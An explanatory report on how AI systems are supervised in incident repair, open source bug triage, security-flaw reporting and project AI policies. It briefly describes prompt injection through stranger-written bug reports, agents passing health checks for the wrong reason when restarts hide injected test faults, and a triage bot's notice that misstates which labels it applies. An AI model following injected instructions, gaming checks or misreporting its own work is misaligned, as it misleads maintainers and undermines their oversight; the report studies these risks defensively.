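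A trial on a small share of traffic also tests the reason for the change. Each of the 20 servers handles 100 orders a minute, so a change that breaks every order on one server affects 100 customers a minute instead of 2,000. But a small trial takes longer. If a fault hits only one order in 1,000, an engineer needs to see about 3,000 orders without a failure to be 95% confident that the fault has gone, which takes half an hour on one server.

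Some problems don't appear until a change reaches every server. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026), a set of 90 simulated failures for testing AI agents, includes a service that gives up on each request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. This works until a brief slowdown makes all the requests time out together. The retries then overload the service, and it stays overloaded after the slowdown ends. A single server with these settings might never send enough retries to cause an overload.

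### Undoing a failed attempt

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe an AI system that treats each repair attempt like a bank transaction, which either goes through completely or leaves no trace. It works in four steps:

1. The system records the current state and computes a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
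3. It computes the score again.
4. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, it undoes the commands in reverse order. Otherwise it keeps the changes.

The system refuses any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

With the older model GPT-4o, the system solved 9 of 13 test problems. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had a single attempt. The exact benefit is uncertain with so few problems. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that a failed attempt often leaves the service in a worse state, so the next plan must also repair that damage.

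Chen and colleagues prove that the severity score after each attempt is never higher than at the start, assuming that every undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of their examples, the score rises from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would experience the higher severity until then. The score can also leave out damage that sets off no alert, such as wrong prices.

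A health check can also pass for the wrong reason, as in the web shop. In eight problems from another test set, the system succeeded by restarting failed components one after another. The test software had injected the faults and didn't recognize the restarted components, so the faults vanished. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work in real systems, especially if the cause is a wrong setting or broken hardware.

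The expected result should therefore cover more than whether the service responds. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agents and models on 12 maintenance tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks that the system worked again, 80.9% of the checks that the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of the checks that they had cleaned up after themselves. The rates aren't strictly comparable because not every task had all three kinds of check, but an engineer who checks only that the service is back would miss many of these failures.

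### When should a person approve the action?

Waiting for approval does harm during an outage that it rarely does in code review, because the failures continue in the meantime. The web shop loses 400 orders a minute, so a ten-minute wait loses 4,000 orders if the proposed action would have worked. Suppose a wrong action breaks every order on all 20 servers for ten minutes before somebody undoes it, which loses another 16,000. Approval then saves orders on average only if more than one proposal in five is wrong, even if the approver stops every wrong action. If the action starts on a single server, a wrong one loses only 800 more orders, and the wait is worthwhile only if more than five proposals in six are wrong.

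This reasoning fails for an action that nobody can undo, because the damage doesn't end after ten minutes. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* gives an example policy that lets the system retry a task on its own, requires one approval for medium-risk actions, and always requires a person for anything that involves data deletion. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also counts permanent configuration edits as high-risk. Changing a setting back doesn't necessarily undo what happened while it was wrong.

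In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue against combining an action's risks into a single score. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of solving a problem, but the restart affects far more of the system and is much harder to reverse. Their method estimates how widely an action's effects would spread, how hard it would be to undo, and how uncertain the prediction is. If any of the three exceeds its limit, the system doesn't carry out the action.

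They tested the method by injecting faults into a demonstration ticket-booking application. A language model acting without the risk check failed or made matters worse in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the full method. But the full method passed 36.5% of decisions to a person. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, about 18% of the actions the system took itself still went wrong. In that case, much of the improvement may come from acting less often.

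### From written suggestions to automatic action

In early research on AI and cloud incidents, models wrote advice for engineers to read. For *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues trained and tested GPT-3-era models on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. Given an incident's title and summary, the models suggested a cause and a way to limit the harm. Twenty-five engineers then rated suggestions for incidents they had handled. The best model's suggested actions scored 3.16 out of 5 for correctness, even after the engineers had picked the best of several suggestions.

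Few of those suggestions would have been checkable. The actions in Microsoft's records averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to include a command, its expected result and a way to undo it. In one case the model suggested that the database team had restarted a service, when the team had resolved a fault in something the service depended on. Ahmed and colleagues present this suggestion as an example of a useful one, but an engineer who followed it would have done something different from what the team did. One of the engineers worried that wrong suggestions would make investigations longer.

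*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) still uses engineers' written actions as the correct answers, although a suggestion that resembles them can fail and other suggestions may work. *SREGym* instead lets agents act on a running system, then checks whether the fault is gone and whether users' requests succeed. Agents using models from early 2026, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, resolved between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures. When a failure had several causes, they tended to find only some of them, so the web shop's engineer could end up with the time limit restored but the discount feature still faulty.

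Google uses an agent called AI Operator on its own systems. The agent acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It can't run commands directly. A separate program performs a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, that program asks a person to approve the action. Engineers can also pause all the agents at once with an emergency stop.

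Papapanagiotou and colleagues report outcomes only for tools that do no more than help people investigate. In a controlled comparison, engineers took 10% less time to limit an incident's harm when they were shown a likely cause. Automatically assembled dashboards shortened that time by about 44% for the incidents they support. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the account doesn't give its success rate.

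*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reports results from a system that acts automatically on Microsoft's cloud network. Each plan includes success criteria and conditions for aborting, and the system blocks actions that could affect too many devices or customers. It resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without human intervention. Fewer than 5% of its actions were unnecessary, and these did not affect customers. The figures are impressive, but Malik works on the network and gives no incident counts. The 90% also excludes unfamiliar failures, which still go to engineers.

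### Telling a user how to solve the problem

Sometimes the fix is something the person who reported the bug has to do. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, May 2026) studied reports that the makers of the Brave web browser had marked as invalid, meaning they required no code change. In 159 of them, someone had posted a reply that seemed to resolve the problem. Language models wrote their own replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each one agreed with the human reply.

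The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, succeeded 68.9% of the time. The table gives the highest score in each category among the 12 tested set-ups.

| Type of report | Reports | Best score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software works as designed | 48 | 88.9% | GPT-5.4 alone |
| Nobody can reproduce the problem | 21 | 74.6% | GPT-5.4 alone |
| User has a question | 13 | 74.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search |
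| Another product is at fault | 20 | 73.3% | GPT-5.4 alone |
| User's settings are wrong | 19 | 70.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro without the list of categories |
| User wants a new feature | 26 | 62.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search |
| A newer version solves the problem | 12 | 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 alone |

These scores probably overstate how well the systems perform. Picking the best of 12 set-ups favours lucky results, particularly in groups of 12 or 13 reports. Gemini judged its own replies, and web search could find answers that people had published after the report. For problems that nobody could reproduce, a "fix" was usually a request for more details.

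More importantly, nobody tried the fixes. Gön and colleagues counted a human reply as successful if, for example, the user reacted with a thumbs-up, or a maintainer closed the report straight afterwards and the user didn't object. Some users who didn't object may have given up. A model's reply could also broadly agree with the human one but name a menu that doesn't exist.

The test also left out reports that Brave had wrongly marked as invalid. The researchers read a random sample of 302 "invalid" reports and found that 60 described real defects. Suppose a system answered those 60, and the 188 that fitted the categories in the table, with advice instead of a code change. Even if it kept its 68.9% success rate on the 188, only about 52% of its replies would be right.

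In one of the wrong replies, a model told a user that the uneven margins on a sidebar button were intentional, but they were a bug that Brave had already fixed in a newer version. Gön and colleagues recommend that support staff review the replies before users see them, and call for fixes that somebody can verify, such as a script that changes a setting. A support worker could check the reply about the sidebar button by installing the newer version and looking at the margins.

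## How is automated triage supervised in practice?

Projects usually let a triage system label reports on its own and sometimes let it post comments, but a person decides whether to close a report, send it to another project or merge a fix. The decisions left to people are mostly those where a mistake is harder to undo. In a GitHub survey of more than 500 maintainers, 60% wanted AI to help triage issues, the bug reports and requests that users post on a project's page.

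### Which actions can a project undo?

| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Label an issue | Change the label | Work that people did or skipped because of the label |
| Comment on an issue | Edit or delete the comment | Email notifications that have already gone out |
| Close an issue | Reopen it | A reporter who may have given up |
| Report a flaw privately to another project | Withdraw the report | The hours its maintainers spent on it |
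| Merge a fix | Revert it | Harm to users who installed it |
| Publish a flaw | Impossible | Attackers who know about it |

The first three take seconds to undo, but only if somebody notices the mistake. If a system closes 600 old issues and is right 95% of the time, 30 live bugs disappear from the list of open issues, and few maintainers read closed ones. A bad merge is harder to undo but easier to notice, because users complain when something breaks.

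A wrong label also does more harm when it starts another process. Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory* describes the triage of Astro, a framework for building websites, as a series of states controlled by issue labels. A separate agent handles each phase and leaves a written report for the next, because a single agent tends to force a fix for a bug that may not exist. In a system like this, one wrong label can cause an agent to try to fix working code.

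### Limiting what the system can do

A rule against merging is safer if the system's account can't merge. On GitHub, an automated workflow acts through a token, a temporary key with a list of permissions. claude-desktop-debian, which packages Anthropic's desktop app for Linux, gives its triage bot a token that can read code and write to issues. The bot can't push code, open or comment on pull requests, or start other workflows.

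These limits matter because strangers write the bug reports that the bot reads, and a report can contain hidden instructions for the model, an attack called prompt injection. With this token, a successful attack could produce a misleading comment but couldn't change the code. The permission to write to issues also allows closing them, so the project's ban on automatic closing depends on its scripts having no step that closes issues.

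A project can also limit who may start an agent. In Pigweed's code repository, a workflow file for TinyUSB, a library for USB devices, allows only the project's owners, members and collaborators to start a coding agent, so a comment from an outsider never triggers use of the token that can make changes.

Developers disagree about how strict supervision should be. In July 2026, developers of the Haskell compiler GHC discussed AI reviews on the ghc-devs mailing list (2026). One advised against letting any model post comments, push code or start test runs without a person in between. Another replied that recent models increasingly resist prompt injection, and the first offered to show working counterexamples. They were discussing an offer to have a person copy the model's output into the project's system by hand. This is slow, but it requires no new permissions and ensures that someone sees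 each comment before it appears.

### Checks before a bot posts its findings

The bot of claude-desktop-debian comments without waiting for a person, so its design relies on checks beforehand. *Issue Triage Pipeline*, the project's own description, sets a limit of three minutes per issue. The main steps are:

1. A script saves the text of the issue, so that maintainers can later see what the bot read even if the reporter edits it.
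2. A model classifies the issue. If it appears to be a bug or a feature request, a second call checks which of the two it is, and a person takes over if the answers differ.
3. A model investigates the source code. For every claim it must give a file, line numbers and an exact quotation.
4. Ordinary programs confirm that the file exists, that the quotation stands where the model placed it, and that any related issue is real.
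5. A fresh model call receives the claims and the source code, but not the first model's reasoning. It has to make the best case for each claim and then the best case against it, before approving, downgrading or rejecting the claim.
6. A script posts the surviving findings with their locations. If none survive, it posts a short note that the bot reached no confident reading and a person will look.

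Step 4 comes before step 5 because a second model may accept an invented name that a text search would expose. A text search can also miss an invented value. Suppose the first model's output lists `qemu` and `virt` as the values a setting accepts, when the real values are `kvm`, `bwrap` and `host`. The model could pass the search by quoting a nearby line that happens to contain the letters "virt". The script therefore extracts the complete list of allowed values from the code, and the second model checks whether the claimed value is on it.

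The bot can apply only labels that the project already uses. It can't apply some of these, including `wontfix`, `invalid` and `help wanted`, because they amount to decisions about the project. It can set a priority, but never the highest one. Each comment with bug findings opens with a notice that the comment is an automated draft and that the bot won't close issues or apply labels beyond triage routing. The part about labels isn't quite accurate, because the bot also chooses priority and topic labels. A reporter could mistake the bot's choice of "low priority" for the maintainer's.

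GitHub's example triage workflow, described in *Meet the Workflows* (2026), is simpler. An agent reads a new issue, researches the code and other issues, posts a comment and picks labels from a predefined list. A project that copies this workflow gets useful labels quickly, but would have to add checks like those in steps 4 and 5 itself.

### Verdicts that need evidence

Prefect, a tool for scheduling and running data jobs, had more than 900 open issues when one of its developers used AI to go through them. The working rule, according to Streed, in *AI-Assisted Triage Needs Receipts*, was that the AI proposes and a person reviews every verdict and every public comment. There were three possible verdicts, and each needed its own evidence:

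- To close an issue, the agent must show that the problem is gone. It can point to the commit that fixed the bug, to removed code, or to a script that no longer reproduces the fault.
- To mark an issue as one to address, it must trace the cause, identify the affected code and describe a concrete fix.
- If it can confirm neither, the issue gets a label and a deadline, after which the project closes it unless somebody has reproduced the problem.

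The agent is not allowed to answer "likely fixed". If it concludes that a rewrite removed a bug, it has to explain what the old code did, what the new code does, and why the difference removes the reported symptom.

Even a careful explanation of this kind can be wrong if nobody runs the program. In one report, a Prefect worker crashed when it waited for a container that had already been removed. The code caught error 404, which Docker, the usual container software, returns for a missing container. But the reporter used Podman, an alternative that is supposed to be compatible with Docker, and Podman returned error 500, which the code didn't catch. An agent that only read the source code would have closed the issue as fixed.

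If a maintainer spent five minutes reviewing each verdict, a figure chosen only for illustration, 900 issues would take 75 hours. That is easier to justify for a single clean-up than for every new report. Much of the time would be spent reviewing proposals to close issues, where mistakes are easiest to miss.

The two projects disagree about whether a wrong comment is worse than none. The designers of the claude-desktop-debian bot argue that a wrong comment can be corrected, while silence leaves the reporter with nothing and the maintainers with nothing to check. Streed considers a mistaken "this was fixed" worse than silence, because it makes users lose trust in the project. They differ partly because the bot offers leads in tentative language and leaves the issue open, whereas Prefect's comments often end a discussion, so an error there does more harm.

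Streed also prefers a confident mistake to a vague answer because somebody will quickly object to the mistake. That seems plausible for a new report, but when an issue has been open for years, the reporter may no longer be reading.

### A gate that checks the form of a report

OpenHands, an open source project that makes AI coding agents, automates a different decision: whether a report is complete enough for somebody to start work. According to the project's *Issue Triage and the ready-for-dev Gate*, the web form labels each new issue as a bug or an enhancement, then a script checks the text for the required parts and, if it finds them, adds the label `ready-for-dev` within about a minute.

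| Repository | What a bug report needs |
|---|---|
| Main application | Steps to reproduce that name a supported way of running the program, a screenshot or video of the fault, and at least one acceptance criterion |
| Library for building agents | A runnable command or code snippet that shows the fault, and at least one acceptance criterion |

An acceptance criterion is a checklist item that must be true once the work is done, such as "a five-character copy returns 5". The person who wants the fix writes it before any code exists. It gives the reviewer an expected result, which bug reports often lack.

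The script checks only that the parts are present. A checklist item that reads "it works" would pass, and so would a command that runs without showing any fault. The label therefore doesn't mean that anyone has reproduced the bug. The script can also reject a good report over a trivial formatting mistake. It recognises headings that start with three hash marks, so if the reporter types two, it treats every section as empty without explaining why.

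The rules are at least predictable, and reporters can run the same script on a draft before submitting it. When an issue arrives without a type label, usually because an agent filed it through the command line, a bot tries to add one within about an hour. If the bot abstains, the issue waits for a person. Contributors also depend on the label, because their pull requests to the main application must refer to an issue that has it.

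### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

Some organisations use AI to find security flaws in software that other people maintain. They can check the findings themselves or leave that to the maintainers who receive the reports. According to Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, such a report appears in a private part of the project's page and reaches whoever administers the repository, often an unpaid volunteer. From the start of 2026 to 29 October, CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, gained 88,601 entries, more than twice as many as in the same period of 2025.

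In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot in which the senders did the first checks. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), gives the steps:

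1. Microsoft's scanning system, MDASH, searched the code with a model trained for security work.
2. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates.
3. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab checked by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a specific fix.
4. The maintainers received a private report with the confirmed flaw and the suggested fix.

The researchers were specialists whose group includes members of the team that won a US government contest for AI systems that find and repair security flaws, according to Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft*.

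The manual checks took about two days per project. With an average of 16.5 reports per project, each report took roughly one person-hour if a single researcher did the work, or nearly seven if all seven researchers worked on it full-time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, estimated that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour. At 30 minutes each, even 2,000 unfiltered findings would have taken the maintainers 1,000 hours, while the 99 reports would take at most 99 hours at an hour each.

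By 15 November, the projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. The other 41 fixes didn't yet protect people who install official releases. The 44 unfixed flaws had all passed the same manual check, so the lack of a fix is little reason to doubt that they are real. A maintainer of Netty, another of the projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time.

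These six projects may not be typical, because they all came from a GitHub programme that funds security work and include well-known software such as Express and Caddy. But FORGE Lab had a similar result with the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports 38 merged fixes from 59 reports, or 64%.

Checks before reporting also discard real flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* analyses the 52 vulnerabilities that MDASH missed in a test on 1,507 known ones. MDASH never found 8 of them, found 10 but rejected them as false alarms, and couldn't produce a working proof of concept for the other 34. A project that ignores every report without a proof of concept would therefore miss some real flaws.

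In one of the 10 wrong rejections, the program used memory after freeing it. The first model wrote only that there would be a risk if some clean-up code freed the memory, and the validation step found no code that did so. A newer model described the same flaw but identified the line that frees the memory, which gave the validator something specific to check.

For Microsoft's own software, the findings appear as alerts in the tools engineers already use to review code, and each gets an owner and a pull request. An outside project has no such arrangement unless its maintainers decide who handles a report.

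### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic looks for flaws on a much larger scale. Its Project Glasswing began in April 2026, and in May the company published a ledger that tracks what happens to its findings. An entry can be with the maintainer, fixed, withdrawn or a duplicate. The table combines two reviews by the security firm VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), with a figure from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

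| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

VulnCheck's main criticism is that vulnerabilities are being found much faster than they are fixed. In two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic's scanner for open source code leaves validation to the maintainers. It cites the project behind curl, a data-transfer tool, which decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

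Anthropic puts its true positive rate, the share of findings that are real, at 94.2%, up from 90.8%. VulnCheck questions how this rate treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. If only withdrawn entries count as errors, 94.3% of the ledger is sound, but the share falls to 71.8% if duplicates count too. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw, so it's reasonable to leave duplicates out of a measure of accuracy. But a maintainer still has to read and recognise each one, so any measure of maintainers' workload should include them.

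At a rate of 94.2%, about two of the 34 curl reports would have been rejected, so the curl result looks hard to reconcile with that figure. The two figures may measure different things, because a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, counts such reports separately. curl is also among the most heavily audited programs, so its remaining faults may be unusually hard to judge, and 34 reports are a tiny part of the ledger.

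The 4,866 reports still with maintainers could be unread, confirmed and waiting for a fix, or rejected without a note in the ledger. It would be a mistake to assume that they are all invalid or that 94.2% of them describe serious flaws. At least 2,770 of them, more than half, have entered this category since early September.

The ledger may also undercount fixes. Anthropic published it in May and didn't update it until September. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects often publish a CVE entry together with a fix. Still, the delay in recording fixes would have to be very long to explain 15 recorded fixes against thousands of new reports. The shortage of fixes is probably real, though its exact size is unknown.

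Sending a patch with the report may help. The security company Trail of Bits does this in a programme for open source projects. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 pull requests and 51 issues, 19 of them already closed with a fix, and leaves out reports made privately. By August the company's public count was 2,036 potential bugs, with 466 fixes merged and 213 waiting for a decision. Fixes had been merged for 23% of the potential bugs, compared with 3% of the entries in Anthropic's ledger. The two programmes cover different projects and kinds of bugs, so patches may explain only part of the gap.

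### Measuring whether triage works

Four measures are useful for judging the quality of triage: the time to a decision, the share of reports that recipients confirm, the share they fix, and the errors found in audits. The total number of findings indicates little about quality.

The time to a decision should include reports that are still waiting. If a project decides six of ten reports within two days and leaves four open for two months, the average for decided reports is two days or less. The share decided within two weeks, 60%, gives a more accurate picture. A longer time isn't always a bad sign. Stenberg (2026) explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Once the curl team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

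The share of reports confirmed should be the number confirmed divided by the number decided, so that undecided reports don't count as failures. Stenberg sorts reports into vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, and slop, which shows the sender what to improve. Many reports of ordinary bugs suggest that the sender misjudges which bugs are security problems, whereas slop suggests that nobody checked the reports.

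The public count by Trail of Bits lists 1,357 of the 2,036 potential bugs as "reported + confirmed", a total that includes reports maintainers closed during triage. As a result, readers can't work out how many reports the projects confirmed, though they can work out how many fixes the projects merged.

The share of reports fixed is fairest when measured on reports of the same age, for example those sent at least 90 days ago. Otherwise, the share will drop when a sender reports more flaws, even if maintainers work as fast as before. It also helps to count merged and released fixes separately. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, fixes were merged for 56% of reports and released for 14%.

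Audits look for mistakes that the other measures miss, such as reports the system closed although the bug remained, or real flaws it never passed on. Projects can easily postpone audits, as claude-desktop-debian has done with its bot. The maintainer can inspect each run's saved records, but the project deletes them after 14 days and does not compare the bot's findings with the eventual fix. One planned measure would compare the files the bot named with those the fix changed. If the bot names files A and B and the fix changes B and C, they share one file out of three. This overlap is easy to compute, but a bot can name the right file and still misunderstand the bug.

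Audits can also show which actions a system is ready to take alone. At Meta, a type of task must already have a clean record before its changes can be merged without human review. For closing issues, the record has to be long, because a small audit can miss many mistakes. If a maintainer rechecks a random 60 of the 600 closed issues from the earlier example and finds no mistakes, as many as 27 of the other 540 could still plausibly be live bugs.

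## What do open source projects ask of people who submit AI-made fixes?

Most projects with written rules on AI accept AI-made fixes if a person has reviewed the change and takes responsibility for it. About half also require contributors to disclose that they used AI. The most useful rules are probably those that require something a maintainer can run, such as a reproduction test, because the submitter then does part of the checking and the maintainer can repeat it.

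Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI rules in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds (67.3%) require substantial human work, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% hold the contributor accountable. Only 31.3% give any guidance on reporting bugs and security flaws. Of the 92 separate AI policy files the researchers tracked, projects created 84 in 2026 and have already revised about half.

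### The rules of the Linux kernel, LLVM and curl

The table compares the rules of three large projects: the Linux kernel, the compiler toolkit LLVM, and curl. The LLVM column covers only the project's AI policy, not its general rules for developers.

| | Linux kernel | LLVM | curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Name any tool that found the problem | Label substantial AI-generated content | Required when reporting a problem that AI found, but not for pull requests |
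| Who answers for the change | The person who signs it off | The contributor, who must be able to answer questions | The submitter, until the merge |
| Reproduction | Try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial | No specific rule | Confirm that the problem exists and works as the AI described |
| Tests | Build and verify the fix, and admit what you couldn't test | No specific rule | Include tests for new functions, or explain how else you tested |
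| Limit on volume | None | None | None |
| Forbidden | AI systems that sign off or send patches | Agents that act without human approval, and AI fixes for beginners' issues | Made-up reports |

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has the most detailed instructions for fixing a bug. It requires an AI system that finds a bug to also write a fix ("This part is not optional") and to drop any fix that doesn't work. The submission must include a note if the AI couldn't build the fix, test it or reproduce the bug. AI agents also "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a person can certify that they have the right to contribute the code.

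These instructions leave a gap because an AI system can verify its fix either with a reproduction test or by repeating its analysis, and a repeated analysis may contain the same misunderstanding as the first. With a reproduction test, maintainers can also check the fix by running the test themselves instead of just reading another argument.

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* requires "a human in the loop", meaning contributors must read and review AI output before asking anyone else to. Its main principle is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. This is close to the break-even rule, but it also counts benefits other than the time saved on writing the fix. Maintainers can label a change that fails this standard "extractive" and ask the contributor to make it smaller or more useful. The policy's examples of good contributions include a pull request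 with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning.

curl asks people who find a problem with AI to verify it and then "write the report yourself", because AI-written reports tend to be wordy and include invented details. The rule on false reports is blunt: "We ban users immediately who submit made up fake reports to the project." AI-written code has to meet the same standards as any other code. If a reviewer can tell that AI helped, the contributor has more work to do.

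### Why the kernel dropped its disclosure tag

In 2026, the kernel's developers introduced an `Assisted-by` tag for patches made with AI. At first it had to name the AI tool and model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the longer form gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. By September the developers were asking for the short form, and by November they had stopped asking for the tag.

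One reason was that few people used the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3 had it, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others ignored it on purpose. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, also noticed that AI systems didn't seem to read the rules.

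Reviewers also couldn't learn what they needed to know from the tag. David Hildenbrand (2026), a kernel developer, wrote that he couldn't tell from it how a contributor had used AI, and that a contributor who left it out might have used AI too. An AI system could have corrected the grammar of a comment or written the whole patch. Others on the Linux kernel mailing list said that they use information about how AI was used to decide how to review a patch and how urgently, but that contributors don't have to provide it in a tag.

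Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to a report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers would rather have this in the covering message than in the permanent record of changes. The Linux kernel project, in its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also asks contributors to record any tool that found the problem. LPAR objects that without a permanent record, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused more defects. This is a loss for research, but a tag that most AI users left out would have been a poor record anyway.

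### Outright bans

Servo, a browser engine project, had one of the broadest bans in May 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the policy: "Contributions must not include content generated by large language models". The ban covered comments and documentation as well as code. Servo's maintainers explained that AI tools made it easy to produce plausible code that the contributor didn't understand and often hadn't tested.

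A ban on AI-made fixes saves reviewing time if people obey it, but it also keeps out good fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) describes offering the game engine Godot a small fix that his team already used in production. He disclosed that AI had helped, and Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 other improvements in its own copy of Godot and now has less reason to offer them. He argues that such rules punish honest contributors, while others learn not to disclose that they used AI.

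Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, also rejects bans on particular tools and wants to judge developers by whether they understand their code. But maintainers usually have to review a patch or question its author to find that out, which takes time that Servo's ban was meant to save.

### What maintainers flag as slop

In their November 2026 study of AI slop, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. After they removed false matches, 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects remained. The machine-learning library transformers and the Python library click accounted for 42% of them. Half of the 76 projects had fewer than five.

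The first flagged pull request dates from July 2024. There were 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026, 342 in May, 327 in June and 335 in July, when the study period ended. Some of the increase may be due to wider use of the word "slop". Projects that close such pull requests without labelling them don't appear in the data.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 labeled pull requests (0.6%), compared with about 85% in an older study of pull requests from before AI coding tools. But maintainers apply the label to work they are rejecting, so the low rate mostly shows that they rarely change their minds. It doesn't show how often they merge AI-made pull requests in general.

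The median flagged pull request changed two files, the same as in the older study. Half of the flagged pull requests that maintainers closed without merging were closed within about six hours.

Contributors disclosed their use of AI from the start in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures can't show whether disclosure affects a pull request's chance of rejection, because the study has no comparable group of AI-made pull requests that maintainers accepted.

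### Which reasons can anyone check?

The researchers read the discussions and sorted maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing pull requests. A pull request could have several reasons, so the numbers in the table overlap.

| Maintainer's reason | All projects | Without transformers and click | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build fails | 42 | 40 | Build the code |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 | Look for the required test or screenshot |
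| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | 48 | Compare the two |
| Breaks the general contribution rules | 88 | 87 | Read the rules |
| Breaks the AI policy | 141 | 90 | Depends on the rule |
| Doesn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 | Run a reproduction test |
| Has no value for the project | 92 | 73 | Ask somebody who knows the project |
| Makes no sense | 122 | 99 | Ask somebody who knows the project |
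| The author's profile | 82 | 68 | Look at the account, which says nothing about the code |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 | 79 | No reliable way |
| No reason given | 439 | 100 | Nothing to check |

Scripts could check for the first few reasons before a maintainer sees the pull request. Violations of AI policies are harder to check for, because a script can detect a missing section in the description but can't establish that somebody secretly used AI. Maintainers cited direct evidence of AI, such as a commit signed by an AI system, in only seven cases.

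A maintainer who has seen hundreds of bad pull requests may correctly recognise another within seconds without being able to explain how. But the contributor has no way to answer "looks AI to me", and nobody can later tell whether it was a mistake. The refined-github project has a better approach, which lets contributors respond with evidence. Its bot closes suspicious pull requests but invites human authors who have tested their change to add a screenshot or video.

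The paper also states that maintainers gave no reason in most cases, but its table lists only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the total. More than three quarters of the 439 came from transformers and click, so the lack of reasons may reflect the habits of maintainers at these two overloaded projects more than open source in general.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests one person can have open at once. The limit applies to everyone without permission to change the project's code. A contributor who reaches it must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count towards the limit. Since August, an organisation can set one limit for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026). Projects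 can also switch off pull requests entirely.

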